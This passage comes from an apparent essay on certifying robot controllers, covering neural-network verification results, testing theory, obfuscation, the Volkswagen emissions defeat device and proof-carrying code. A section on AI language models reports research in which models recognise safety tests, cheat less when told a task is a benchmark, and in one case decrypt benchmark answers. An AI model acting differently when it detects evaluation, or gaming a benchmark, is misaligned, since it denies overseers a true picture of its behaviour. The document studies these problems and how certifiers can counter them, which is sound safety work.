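To avoid trying the patterns one by one, the best tools first calculate a range for each unit. For example, if $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and $x_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, then $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A unit that receives this difference is always on, so the tool can skip the case in which it is off. The tool splits the problem into cases only for units that could be on or off, and drops a case as soon as the ranges rule out a violation.

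The competition's main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. Results varied widely between sets. The 2025 main track had 16 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Tasks | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
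|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a range of flight situations | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Safety throughout a bounded range of states | 12 | 12 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 99 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 | 18 |
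| Image recognition (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixel values | 45 | 36 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every task for the largest network but only 62% of the tasks for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The type of network and the range of inputs the proof has to cover both matter. If the inputs can change only slightly, most units stay on or stay off, which leaves few cases to check.

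Many of the proofs cover very small ranges. In the indoor robot tasks, the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns about 0.00025 degrees. If each proof covers a hundredth of a millimetre either way, a certifier would need 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of movement in one direction, for one object and one view. All 36 of the settled traffic-sign tasks were violations, so no tool in the competition proved that any of the traffic-sign networks would keep the right label.

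Some networks remain hard to verify even when their developers train them to withstand small changes to their inputs. Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. It failed to settle 2,994 of them, or 5% overall and 14% for one network. A certifier might accept a classifier with a few unsettled images but reject a robot with a few unsettled situations in which it could hit someone.

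The safety certificates for control tasks are closest to the certifier's question, because they concern how a system behaves over time. A certificate describes a set of states that contains no dangerous ones. If no single cycle leads out of the set, a system that starts inside it stays safe forever. If someone can find such a set, they can answer a question about endless runs by checking single cycles. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, but these systems had only two to six numbers describing their state, while a robot with a camera has thousands.

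### How reliable the verdicts are

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to support an answer with a valid violation. α,β-CROWN did so once, while a new tool called Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI model Claude to write the code, came second. It settled 3,108 tasks and received no penalties.

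When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A verdict of "no violation" is harder to check. The tool Act reported that the requirement held in all 200 transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN could prove it in only 123. Act received no penalty, but the designers of these tasks had removed most of the ones with violations and warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. Act also made 10 errors elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

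Rounding is another source of doubt. A requirement is an exact mathematical statement, but computers round numbers, and two computers that add the same numbers in different orders may get slightly different results. An input very close to the boundary can count as a violation on one computer and not on another. A certifier therefore needs a proof that allows for the rounding on the robot's own processor.

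### Hard in theory, often manageable in practice

The competition also included 100 networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables each, like the network in the hardness proof. Four tools settled all of them, with a time limit averaging about 100 seconds. A hundred variables have about $10^{30}$ combinations of values, but modern programs for solving logical formulas routinely handle random formulas of this size. Hardness proofs concern how the time grows for the worst formulas, which may be much larger or harder to solve than the ones in the test.

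Many robot programs have a structure that makes them much easier to check than one would expect from their number of states. Suppose the last instruction before the warehouse robot moves is "if the reading indicates a person, wait". A verifier can prove from this instruction alone that the robot obeys the aisle rule, whether it has 300 bits of memory or 300 million. A verifier can also check a huge set of states at once. For example, the description "bit 7 is 0" covers half the states of a 300-bit memory, and a single proof may show that the robot is safe in all of them.

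Such methods have worked on practical designs. Luckcuck and colleagues list studies that used model checking as a step towards certifying pilotless aircraft, and others that verified control algorithms for surgical robots. These successes often depend on a simplified model of the robot.

A certifier can also avoid some of the hardest cases by limiting how long the robot runs. A robot with a 300-bit counter might behave well for $2^{300}$ cycles and then enter an occupied aisle. It lacks the property, but at ten cycles a second the violation would take more than $10^{81}$ years to occur. If a robot clears its memory at the start of every eight-hour shift, the certifier needs to rule out violations only in the first 288,000 cycles. A list of the readings from one shift would be enough to prove a violation, so this question is in NP instead of being PSPACE-hard. The problem may still be very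 large, because the verifier has to consider 288,000 consecutive cycles.

Wareham's results limit this optimism. On standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, can judge all but a small number of robot teams correctly. But these results cover all possible teams, including those built to imitate a logical formula, and not only the robots on sale.

A manufacturer may also make a design harder to check, deliberately or by accident. For one set of competition tasks, a program called Relusplitter rewrote networks so that they behaved exactly as before but had more units that could be either on or off. The verification tool α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 tasks, while the fifth-best tool on this set settled 78%.

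### What P = NP would and would not change

If P equals NP, which is still an open question, there is a polynomial-time method that finds a dangerous reading in any controller that has one and correctly certifies when there is none. Inspecting a single cycle would then be feasible in the theoretical sense.

If P = NP, a polynomial-time method could also find a proof of at most $n$ symbols for a statement whenever one exists. Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether such a proof exists in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. A computer can try every string up to that length, but with $n = 1000$ it would not finish before the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation. For a certifier, the statement to prove could be "this robot never enters an occupied aisle".

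Even if P = NP, the practical benefit might be small, because a polynomial-time method can be too slow to run. A proof that P = NP might also not provide a usable method. PSPACE might still be larger than P, in which case checking unlimited runs of a program with $b$ bits would remain infeasible in the worst case.

A proof that P and NP differ would change less, because certifiers already assume this. It would confirm that no polynomial-time method can check every controller, but the tools that settled 94% of the competition's tasks would work as well as before.

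Neither answer would help a certifier who has only the robot and its copies, because faster computation would not let them learn more from each test of a combination lock.

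## What the design adds to the tests

A certifier would need 3 billion years to find the robot's combination lock by testing, but only minutes by reading the table. Twenty of the 210 entries hold the combination, one for each state from 1 to 20, and finding them takes at most 200 look-ups. More generally, Peled and colleagues note that the time to check a property of an unknown machine grows exponentially with its number of states, while checking the same property of a known machine can be done in polynomial time.

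By reading the table, the certifier also learns which test to run. Feeding the combination to a copy takes 20 cycles, and one more cycle, with a dummy in the aisle, shows whether the physical robot's behavior matches its table.

If the table contains no lock, the certifier still has to find out whether the robot on the bench follows it. The factory may have loaded a different version of the program, or a wire may be loose. Write $L_D$ for the set of runs that the design allows. Inspection can show that all of these runs are acceptable, and tests can show that the robot produces the same runs as the design:

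$$L_D \subseteq L_P \quad\text{and}\quad L_R = L_D, \quad\text{so}\quad L_R \subseteq L_P.$$

Peled and colleagues recommend this division of labour to any developer who has a model of the system or can feasibly build one.

### Checking that the robot matches its table

In 1956, Moore raised the second step as a maintenance problem, in which an engineer has a machine's design and wants to know whether the machine still works as designed. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, define a checking sequence as a series of inputs that exposes every faulty machine with no more states than the design. Such a machine can be faulty in two ways: it may take the wrong action or move to the wrong next state.

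When there are no extra states to allow for, the W-method amounts to checking the warehouse robot's 210 entries one at a time. The tester sees a wrong action immediately but can detect a wrong next state only from the robot's responses to further readings.

With $n$ states and $p$ inputs, the length of this test is proportional to $pn^3$. The figure of 93,000 steps for the warehouse robot comes from this relationship. Lee and Yannakakis report that some designs need a test of this length, so no general method can do much better.

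The method relies on a reset that works, or on a supply of fresh copies. In 1964, Frederick Hennie found a way to test without a reset if the design has a distinguishing sequence, a series of inputs to which every state responds differently. Not every design has one, and Hennie's method for the others can take exponentially long. Lee and Yannakakis later found a faster method that makes random choices and has a high probability of producing a valid checking sequence. The sequence's length is proportional to $pn^3 + n^4 \log n$, which is under a million steps for the warehouse robot. Yannakakis (2006), in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, adds that tests without a reset may not reveal which state the robot started in. They can still establish which state it ends in, which is enough for a certifier about to put it into service.

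A manufacturer can make these tests much shorter by building in a status message, a command that makes the robot report its internal state. The tester then only has to try each entry once and ask for the state after each step, which takes fewer than 10,000 steps for the warehouse robot. If the status message might be faulty, sending it twice in a row in each state is enough to check it.

All these figures are for a robot with no more states than its design, and each extra state still multiplies the testing time by ten. Testers cannot count the states from outside, but a certifier who opens the robot can measure its memory. Storing 21 states takes at least five bits, which have 32 possible settings, so even a robot with the minimum memory has 11 settings that are not in the design. Tests that allow for all 11 would take about 450,000 years on one robot, or more than five months on a million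 copies. Reading out the stored program and comparing it with the approved file is far quicker. Testers can then concentrate on the processor, sensors and wiring.

A certifier may also want to judge tests that the manufacturer has already run. Vaandrager and Melse give an algorithm that can confirm that a set of tests catches every fault within a few steps of the design's normal routes. Its running time grows with the square of the size of the test set. They also show that three well-known methods for generating tests do not always meet this standard, although these methods catch every fault when the number of extra states is small enough.

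### When the design is missing or out of date

When there is no design, black-box checking can learn a model to use instead while it looks for violations. Pellen and colleagues compared this method with learning the complete model first. For 118 violations in systems simple enough to learn completely, black-box checking needed on average 3% as many trials.

Black-box checking needs almost as many trials as learning the complete model when the system is good. Pellen and colleagues examined 43 systems that met at least one of their requirements, and fully checking one took on average 92% as many trials as learning the model. A certifier can therefore use black-box checking to reject bad robots quickly, but approving a good one takes nearly as much work as reconstructing its design. The approval also depends on an assumed limit on the number of states.

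The same experiments illustrate how a detailed design helps testers. A typical requirement is that a response may follow only after a request. It does not specify how to get the machine into a state where it would respond, which might take several other steps. Testers can find those steps in a detailed design, but without one they have to search for them. Some of the systems accepted up to 200 different inputs, so trying every sequence was feasible only for about two steps beyond a known state.

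An outdated design is still useful. *Adaptive model checking* starts from an inaccurate model, such as one engineers wrote before a recent modification, and uses failed predictions to correct it. This takes less work than learning a model from nothing, as long as the old one is not completely obsolete.

### Using the code to see what the tests missed

Access to the code also lets a tester record which parts of it have run during the tests. The share that has run at least once is called code coverage. If a programmer wrote the warehouse robot's lock as a separate block of instructions, a coverage report after a million ordinary tests would list that block as never run, and the certifier could then read the block.

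A high coverage figure is weaker evidence than it may appear. Tests can exercise all 200 entries for states 1 to 20, which is 95% of the table, but miss the ten dangerous entries because the robot never enters an occupied aisle. If the robot instead runs a short program that looks up its actions in a stored table, every line of the program runs within a few cycles, so code coverage reaches 100% even if the tests never exercise the lock. The tester then has to measure coverage of the table.

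Eder's *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* describes a series of studies of a robot that hands objects to people. The researchers adapted a method from microchip design in which one program generates tests, a simulator runs the robot's actual control code, and automatic checkers flag violations of requirements, some based on international safety standards for robots. The researchers measured how much of the code, the requirements, and the combinations of situations the tests covered.

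The researchers compared several ways of generating tests. Random tests are easy to generate, but a handover needs a person who does sensible things in a sensible order, and random actions rarely produce that. The researchers also derived tests from a formal model of the robot and the person. Within set limits, these tests covered the requirements and combinations of situations more effectively than random tests. In a third approach, simulated people had beliefs, goals and plans, and a learning program chose the beliefs that led to the most coverage. It settled on a good set in under three hours. This approach covered at least as much as the formal models, and the simulated people were easier to write. However, the researchers compared only coverage, and greater coverage does not necessarily mean finding more faults.

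Peled and colleagues warn that looking at the code to choose tests can bias them. For example, if a programmer forgot that people sometimes crouch, the program will have no instructions for crouching people, and a tester who aims to run every instruction will have no reason to test with a crouching person.

### Designs that nobody can follow

So far, the design has been accurate and readable, but a manufacturer could hand over an accurate program that is impossible to understand. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but its text is unintelligible. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) defines an ideal form of obfuscation called a virtual black box, in which someone who has the rewritten text can feasibly work out only what they could feasibly work out by running the program. Inspecting a robot's program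 in this form would reveal only what tests could reveal, so a certifier who received it would be no better off than one with no design.

Barak and colleagues proved, in work first presented in 2001, that no method can do this for every program. The proof is based on two programs that share two secret numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first outputs $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and 0 otherwise. The second takes the text of a program, runs that program on $\alpha$, and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$. The text of the first program, however scrambled, reveals something that tests do not, because anyone who has it can give it to the second program and get a 1. Someone who can only run the two programs has no text to give, and cannot feasibly tell them from a pair in which the first program always outputs 0.

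The full, stronger result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, Barak and colleagues construct programs whose original text anyone can recover from any rewritten version, although tests alone do not reveal even one particular bit of that text.

This gives a certifier little reassurance, because it shows only that obfuscation cannot hide the workings of certain contrived programs. It might still be possible to obfuscate ordinary robot programs, and weaker forms of obfuscation might work for all programs. Barak and colleagues proposed one such form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. They saw only a very slight hope of achieving it, but *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded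 Assumptions* (2020) gave a construction that is secure if certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

Rewriting a program in this way removes the clues human readers rely on, such as a variable named "combination" or a block of instructions with no obvious purpose. More generally, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some programs have rare behaviours that no feasible inspection can find.

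### Disarming a trigger without finding it

A certifier who cannot find a trigger may still be able to stop it from working. The warehouse robot's lock needs 20 correct readings in a row, so returning the robot to its starting state after every 19 cycles keeps the lock shut, whatever the combination is. The reset also erases everything else the robot was keeping track of, which may make the robot useless. Resetting does not stop a trigger that consists of a single reading.

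For some calculations, a technique called self-correction deals with single inputs too. Suppose that the correct output is a linear function $f$, so that $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$, and that all numbers wrap round at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. Instead of asking the controller for $f(x)$, the user picks a random number $r$, asks for $f(x+r)$ and $f(r)$, and subtracts:

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

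Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a completely random input. If the controller answers one input in a million incorrectly, the corrected answer is wrong at most about two times in a million, even when $x$ is the trigger. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors even rarer.

Self-correction works because the correct answers to different questions are related in a known way. When a robot has to recognise a person in a camera image, the correct answers for different images have no such relation. Adding a random image to a picture of an aisle produces noise, and the controller's answer for the noise does not help to calculate the answer for the aisle. Self-correction therefore protects some of a robot's arithmetic but not its interpretation of camera images.

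### Which designs a certifier can refuse

Reading a design may help little even when nobody has scrambled it. Barak and colleagues conjectured what later authors call the Black-Box Hypothesis. It concerns questions about what circuits compute, where a circuit is a network of logic gates without memory. The hypothesis is that if a feasible method can answer such a question correctly for every circuit by reading it, then a feasible method can also answer it with tests alone. Tests cannot feasibly find a circuit's one dangerous input among $2^{300}$, so if the hypothesis is true, no feasible method of reading can always find it either. The hypothesis would therefore also imply that P and NP differ.

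Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, called the original hypothesis a major open problem, but proved versions of it for much weaker readers. In one version, the readers are themselves circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple gates. Given the text of an arbitrary circuit, these readers cannot answer any question about its behaviour unless the answer is the same for every circuit. Most experts believe there is no easy way to find out whether a circuit has an input that makes it output 1, and Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, conjecture that the original hypothesis is false only if there is one.

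The warehouse robot's table is consistent with this, because the hypothesis is about methods that have to work for every circuit. Barak and colleagues' contrived programs show that reading can reveal more than testing when the method has to work only for a chosen set of designs. A certifier can choose the set by refusing any design that is not in a readable form, and obfuscation is then no longer a threat because scrambled code gets no certificate.

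One experiment that Eder describes suggests that manufacturers can make their software easier to verify with modest extra effort. Researchers rewrote three open-source robot navigation programs in SPARK, a restricted programming language designed for automatic proof. The new code was about 30% longer and ran at much the same speed. Checks inserted by the compiler exposed several bugs, and automatic tools completed up to 97% of the required proofs in under ten minutes. These proofs ruled out most errors that could crash the program, such as reading beyond the end of a list, but did not show that the robots would avoid people.

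Learned controllers are harder to classify. A certifier can read every parameter of a neural network, but no engineer chose each one for a recorded reason. Code coverage does not help, because a single input runs nearly every line of the program that evaluates the network. A practical standard is to call a network readable if a tool can determine from its parameters whether it meets the requirement. By that standard, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 verification competition are readable, and the traffic-sign networks are only partly readable.

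A manufacturer could try to make a learned controller readable by submitting a table that describes what the network does. The certifier could inspect the table easily, but would have to show that the network matches it. Even if the network has no more states than the table, the length of a conformance test grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs. A controller that takes a 300-pixel black-and-white image as input has $2^{300}$ possible inputs, so tests could not check even one state of its table.

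## Robots that respond to being tested

Tests can show that a robot matches its design only if the robot behaves in the tests as it will in use. But a manufacturer can build a robot whose behaviour depends on whether a certifier is testing it, or on what the certifier decides. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use such a robot to prove that, under certain assumptions, no verifier can judge every robot correctly, even a verifier that reads the robot's whole program and chooses its own tests.

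### A robot that waits for the verdict

In this theorem, the verifier has the robot's complete program and tests the robot in rounds. In each round, the verifier chooses the next sensor reading and observes the response, so it can take the robot through the start of any possible run. After a finite number of rounds, the verifier must stop and answer "yes" or "no". The robot can follow the verifier's progress, including this verdict.

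Applied to the warehouse robot, the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some verifier judges every robot correctly.
2. Build a robot that waits in every cycle until the verifier answers "yes". From then on, it enters every aisle, including occupied ones. If the verifier answers "no", or never tests the robot, the robot keeps waiting.
3. If the verifier answers "yes", the robot can go on to enter an occupied aisle, so "yes" is wrong.
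4. If the verifier answers "no", it would have done so after any other test too, because the proof assumes that a "no" does not depend on the test chosen. The robot therefore never receives a "yes" and never enters an aisle. It has the property, so "no" is wrong.

This result covers every regular, non-trivial requirement, as does the robot version of Rice's theorem. For requirements that an idle robot would break, the construction is reversed in the same way.

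The proof does not use the halting problem, so limiting the robot's memory does not help. The robot only has to remember whether a "yes" has arrived, which takes one bit. Giving the verifier more computing power does not help either, because the robot never has to predict the verdict. The theorem still applies if the verifier is a human expert or an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

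### Why refusing this robot counts as a mistake

A certifier could read this robot's program in a minute, see that it would drive into people once approved, and sensibly refuse it. Under the theorem, the refusal counts as a mistake because the robot never does anything wrong if it is refused.

This depends on which runs count as possible. In the proof, a run in which the robot receives a "yes" counts as possible only if this verifier might give one. A certifier could instead treat approval as a sensor reading that may arrive at any time. The robot then has a possible run that is dangerous, so "no" is the right answer.

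Even if the theorem holds, a certifier who refuses every robot of this kind can still be sound. Refusing them hurts only the makers of robots that would behave well until they are approved.

### Which certifiers escape the theorem

The simplest escape is to answer "don't know". The robot receives no "yes" and keeps waiting, and the certifier has said nothing false.

A certifier can also hide the verdict. If no information about it reaches the robot, the robot's actions cannot depend on it, and the proof fails. Hiding it completely is difficult, though, because an approved robot goes to a warehouse and a refused one goes back to the factory, so a robot that can tell the two places apart can work out the verdict.

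A certifier with copies of a robot can send one copy a false approval and watch what it does. If the copy drives at a dummy in the aisle, the certifier rejects the design. A robot might wait a month after approval before changing its behaviour, so the certifier also needs to read its program to find out how long to watch.

A verifier that answers at random can be right about this robot almost every time. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability $q$, whatever test it runs. If $q$ is greater than zero, the robot receives a "yes" and enters an occupied aisle in some possible run, so it lacks the property and every "no" is correct. A verifier that approves the robot one time in a million is therefore right the other 999,999 times, while one that always refuses it is always wrong. No certifier would want to approve a dangerous robot occasionally to make its refusals correct, which is another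 sign that the theorem's mistaken "no" has little practical importance.

The remaining assumption is that a "no" must not depend on which test the verifier chooses. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call this "quite strong", but argue that a reliable verifier has to satisfy it. Without this assumption, a verifier still cannot always be right. If one test would lead to a "yes" and another to a "no", the robot has a dangerous run after the first test. The correct answer is therefore "no", and the verifier gets it wrong whenever it chooses the first test.

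### Robots that consult the verifier

In their 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove a related result about a module that checks interactions between robots while they work. The module receives the programs of two robots, the second robot's internal state and the situation it faces. It must determine whether the first robot's next action towards the second will satisfy a requirement, for example that no robot may send another into an occupied aisle.

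Suppose a warehouse robot meets another robot waiting outside an occupied aisle and can send it one of two instructions, "enter" or "wait". Both robots run the same program, so the first gets a copy of its own program by reading the second's. It then uses the module to predict whether a robot with that program would give an acceptable instruction in this situation. If the module outputs "yes", the robot sends "enter", which is unacceptable because the aisle is occupied. If the module outputs "no", the robot sends "wait", which is acceptable, so the module is wrong in both cases.

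The robot must be able to run the module, or at least consult it, with limited memory. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore consider only "feasible" modules, which always finish within time and memory limits that depend on the size of their inputs. These limits do not have to be polynomial, so "feasible" has a looser meaning here than in complexity theory. If robots have unlimited memory, the result also holds for modules that exceed these limits. In the theorem about waiting for a verdict, the verifier can be arbitrarily large and slow because the robot never has to run it.

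This result is easier for a certifier to avoid. The robot cannot contradict a module it cannot consult, so the certifier can keep the module secret or make it too large to run on a robot. The proof also does not cover a module that makes random choices, because the robot and the certifier may receive different answers. The certifier can also refuse any program that consults the module. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann object that a programming system with this restriction would not be general enough, but they also list limiting the permitted programs as one way to make verification practical.

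They conclude that nobody can rely on an "ethical governor", a program that verifies whether a robot's interactions will always be ethical. The proof applies to a governor that has to predict the robot's choice. It doesn't cover a monitor that intercepts the message "enter" after the robot has chosen it and blocks it if the aisle is occupied, because that monitor doesn't need to predict the choice.

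### The Volkswagen emissions tests

A machine that can detect a test can mislead the certifier, even if it has no information about the verdict. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted installing software that detected emissions tests and lowered the cars' emissions during them. The software was in about 585,000 diesel cars sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

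US regulators tested the Volkswagen cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Each test followed a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected the sequence, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the ordinary signals the software used: the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

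In 2012, after parts failed in some customers' cars, Volkswagen engineers suspected that the software was wrongly keeping cars in test mode on the road and overstressing their exhaust systems. They changed it so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it recognised a test. They also made the software rely more on the steering angle, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in older cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement. After the update, a certifier who had already tested the fleet would have faced cars that were better at recognising tests.

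Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that, on the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. In the official laboratory test, these two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half the limit or less. The third car, a BMW, met the limit on every type of route except hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

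A road test could still have missed the problem. Emissions from one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but they were below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they had tested, and did not identify the software. California's regulator and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company's engineers gave false technical reasons and offered repairs that did not address the cause. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions, told California officials that the cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. The company formally admitted the deception two weeks later.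 Volkswagen's criminal penalty was $2.8 billion. The university's project had received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

The software worked like the warehouse robot's combination lock in reverse, because the rare sequence was the official test and it triggered good behaviour. Testing more copies in the same way would not have helped, since every car would have detected the test and passed. But almost any ordinary drive in one of the cars could have revealed that it behaved differently outside the test.

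The regulators also lacked the true design, which the verifier in the theorem has. Manufacturers had to describe every device that altered the emission controls, and Volkswagen left this one out. The affair is therefore evidence about certifiers who rely on predictable tests and the manufacturer's own description. It does not show that a certifier with the complete program would have failed. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such devices.

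### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect tests, but AI language models can now recognise tests without being programmed to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, which are easy to confuse.

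In many experiments, models' answers rarely mention being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with downloadable parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* and found at least a weak sign of this in 0.17% to 6.1% of answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

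Although the models rarely mentioned being tested, Heidari and colleagues could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations from the internal activity of each of the six models. This activity barely predicted which answers would mention a test. A certifier who counts explicit remarks will therefore underestimate how often a model recognises a test.

Rates of evaluation awareness are higher when the most capable models face safety tests. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that the scenarios were tests, and the company did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates for its model Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because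 of its evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test and that this affects a specific choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A certifier would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a test result.

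*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which two models were given a task they could cheat on, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The study covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, tests that are easy to recognise will make the newer model look more honest than it is.

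At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The models may have done badly in tests partly because they guessed the purpose wrongly. A certifier who relied on those tests would have overestimated the models' failure rate, which is safer than the Volkswagen error but still inaccurate.

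A test result can also be worthless if the system recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model that was supposed to find information on the web worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

All these measurements come from models that work with text and software, so they do not give a rate for robots. Physical tests might be easier for a robot to recognise, because a dummy does not move like a person and a test hall does not look like a busy warehouse, or the robot's controller might be too simple to use these differences. Still, the models show that a learned controller can come to behave differently in tests even if its manufacturer is honest. A certifier therefore cannot rule this out by trusting the manufacturer or searching the code for a deliberate test detector.

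### How realistic a test has to be

A certifier can limit the damage by making tests hard to distinguish from use. Suppose someone receives the complete sensor readings from one trial, which is equally likely to be a test or ordinary use, and has to guess which it was. Let $g$ be the probability that the best possible guess is right. If failures depend only on the robot's readings and actions, its failure rates in tests and in use satisfy

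$$|p_{\text{use}} - p_{\text{test}}| \le 2g - 1.$$

If nobody can guess better than a coin toss, $g$ is one half and the two rates are equal, however the robot works and whatever its manufacturer intended. If the best guess is right 51% of the time, the rates can differ by up to two percentage points. That is acceptable for a robot that stacks boxes and can occasionally drop one. A claim of one failure in a million trials would require the best guess to be right less than 50.00005% of the time. For the Volkswagens, $g$ was close to 1, so the laboratory results put almost no limit on what the cars could emit on the road.

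The certifier can measure how well particular people or programs guess whether a robot is being tested, but cannot show that no better method of guessing exists. One way to avoid this problem is to record the sensor readings of robots at work and replay them to a simulated copy, which receives exactly what a working robot received. This works only until the copy acts differently from the recorded robot. If the copy turns left where the original turned right, the recording no longer contains what the copy's camera should show, and a simulator has to generate the readings from then on.

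## Building robots so that they can be checked

The impossibility and hardness results apply to a verifier who must judge any robot they are given. A certifier can instead set conditions on what manufacturers submit. Someone who designed a robot to be safe presumably has reasons to believe that it is, and the certifier can require those reasons in a form that a computer can check.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

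Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this with packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. These filters run inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty one could corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee called their method proof-carrying code. It works as follows:

1. The user of the code publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, the policy was that a filter may read only the message and its own 16 bytes of working memory, and may write only to that memory.
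2. The producer writes the program, finds a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The user's computer derives from the program a logical statement that, if true, guarantees obedience to the policy. It then checks that the proof establishes this statement. If so, the program can run at full speed with no further checks.

The check does not depend on the producer's honesty. Altering the program usually changes the statement that must be proved, so the old proof no longer fits. If an altered program still passes the check, it is still safe.

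The method depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find, which Necula describes in *Proof-Carrying Code* as a common belief. For the packet filters, finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no human help, and checking it took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the combined length of the program and proof, at about 2 microseconds per byte for all four filters, which had between 8 and 47 instructions. The checker was about five pages of code, short enough for a suspicious user to rewrite from scratch.

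A certifier who demands proofs therefore leaves the difficult search for a proof to the manufacturer. Englert and colleagues propose requiring a checkable proof as part of type approval, the procedure authorities already use for car models. They name Coq, Isabelle and ACL2 as suitable proof tools. They also want each machine to keep a digitally signed log, like a flight recorder, so that investigators can find out what happened if it still malfunctions.

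The undecidability theorems imply that some safe robots will still fail to get a certificate. Loops are usually the hardest part of finding a certificate. For each loop, the producer needs an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. The safety certificates for control tasks in the verification competition are invariants of this kind.

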